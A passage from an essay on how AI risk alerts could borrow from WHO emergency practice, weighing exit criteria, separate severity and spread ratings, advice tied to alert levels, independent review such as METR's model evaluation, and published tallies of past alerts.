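An alert should have an exit criterion from the start, though this is supported only by analogy. The polio emergency has no such criterion, and nobody has compared similar alerts with and without one. The best indirect sign that officials would use a criterion is WHO's polio lists, which have published time limits. Fourteen countries and territories changed status after a single meeting in October 2025. An AI criterion would have to concern something that can improve. For example, an alert about a broken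 safeguard could end once outside testers had tried for 90 days to break its replacement and failed.

The main objection is that whoever controls the criterion can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with the CB-2 threshold. If they published the old wording next to the new, with a rating under each, readers could see whether a lower rating reflected less danger or a changed criterion. Forbidding changes would be a worse answer, because AI tests go out of date quickly and a criterion from 2026 might measure nothing useful by 2029.

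There is better evidence for stating severity separately from spread, though it comes from other fields. WHO's lack of a severity measure added to the confusion over H1N1, and students in the road-salting experiment made better decisions when their forecast included a probability. For AI, severity would mean how much harm a capability could do, and spread would mean how many people could use it. One rating is not enough for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, because they have the same underlying capabilities, but Anthropic gives the version with looser safeguards only to vetted users. But severity is hardest to judge early on, when a warning is most useful, and politicians could quote whichever figure suited them.

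There is evidence both for and against tying actions to alert levels. The United States dropped its colour-coded terrorism alerts partly because people could not tell what to do about them, and after WHO's pandemic announcement some people held their breath each morning to test themselves for the virus. Clear instructions would have helped in both cases. But in 2009 the highest pandemic phase activated vaccine contracts whether or not the virus was severe, and US presidents keep old emergencies in force because sanctions depend on them. An AI alert should therefore come with advice, while expensive measures should need a separate decision. Governments can ignore advice, however, as Germany apparently did after WHO listed it as infected with wild poliovirus. Anthropic's thresholds avoid this problem by linking safeguards directly to a model's rating, but this gives the company a reason not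 to raise the rating.

Some evidence also supports independent review. WHO's secrecy about its H1N1 advisers was a major reason people became suspicious, and Congress ended the US COVID-19 emergency about a month before the president had planned to. In AI, outside review exists but is limited. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 might greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. It had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The work was unpaid, and METR did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

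METR published these limits at the top of its summary, while WHO made no comparable disclosure about the paid advisers who wrote its 2004 guidance on antivirals. A reviewer with a right to see all the evidence, and to publish without the developer's edits, would provide a stronger check. But independent reviewers can still fear blame. The polio committee consists of outside experts, and it has supported one extension after another. A reviewer of AI alerts might be just as reluctant to risk ending one too early.

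The case for publishing a tally of past alerts rests only on analogy. People in the 2016 tornado surveys greatly underestimated the share of false warnings, and a tally would give them the right figure. But it might not make them respond better, because in the earlier tornado study people's beliefs about false alarms did not predict what they did. No experiment mentioned here gave people a running tally and measured their response to the next warning.

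A tally could also do harm, because officials who expected a bad score might stay silent about uncertain dangers. Someone would also have to decide whether an alert that preceded no incident was false or had prevented one. The tally would grow slowly, as WHO's short list of declarations shows. Smaller, more frequent decisions would build a record sooner. Anthropic could start with the requests its safeguards block, and publish each year how many it later judged harmless.
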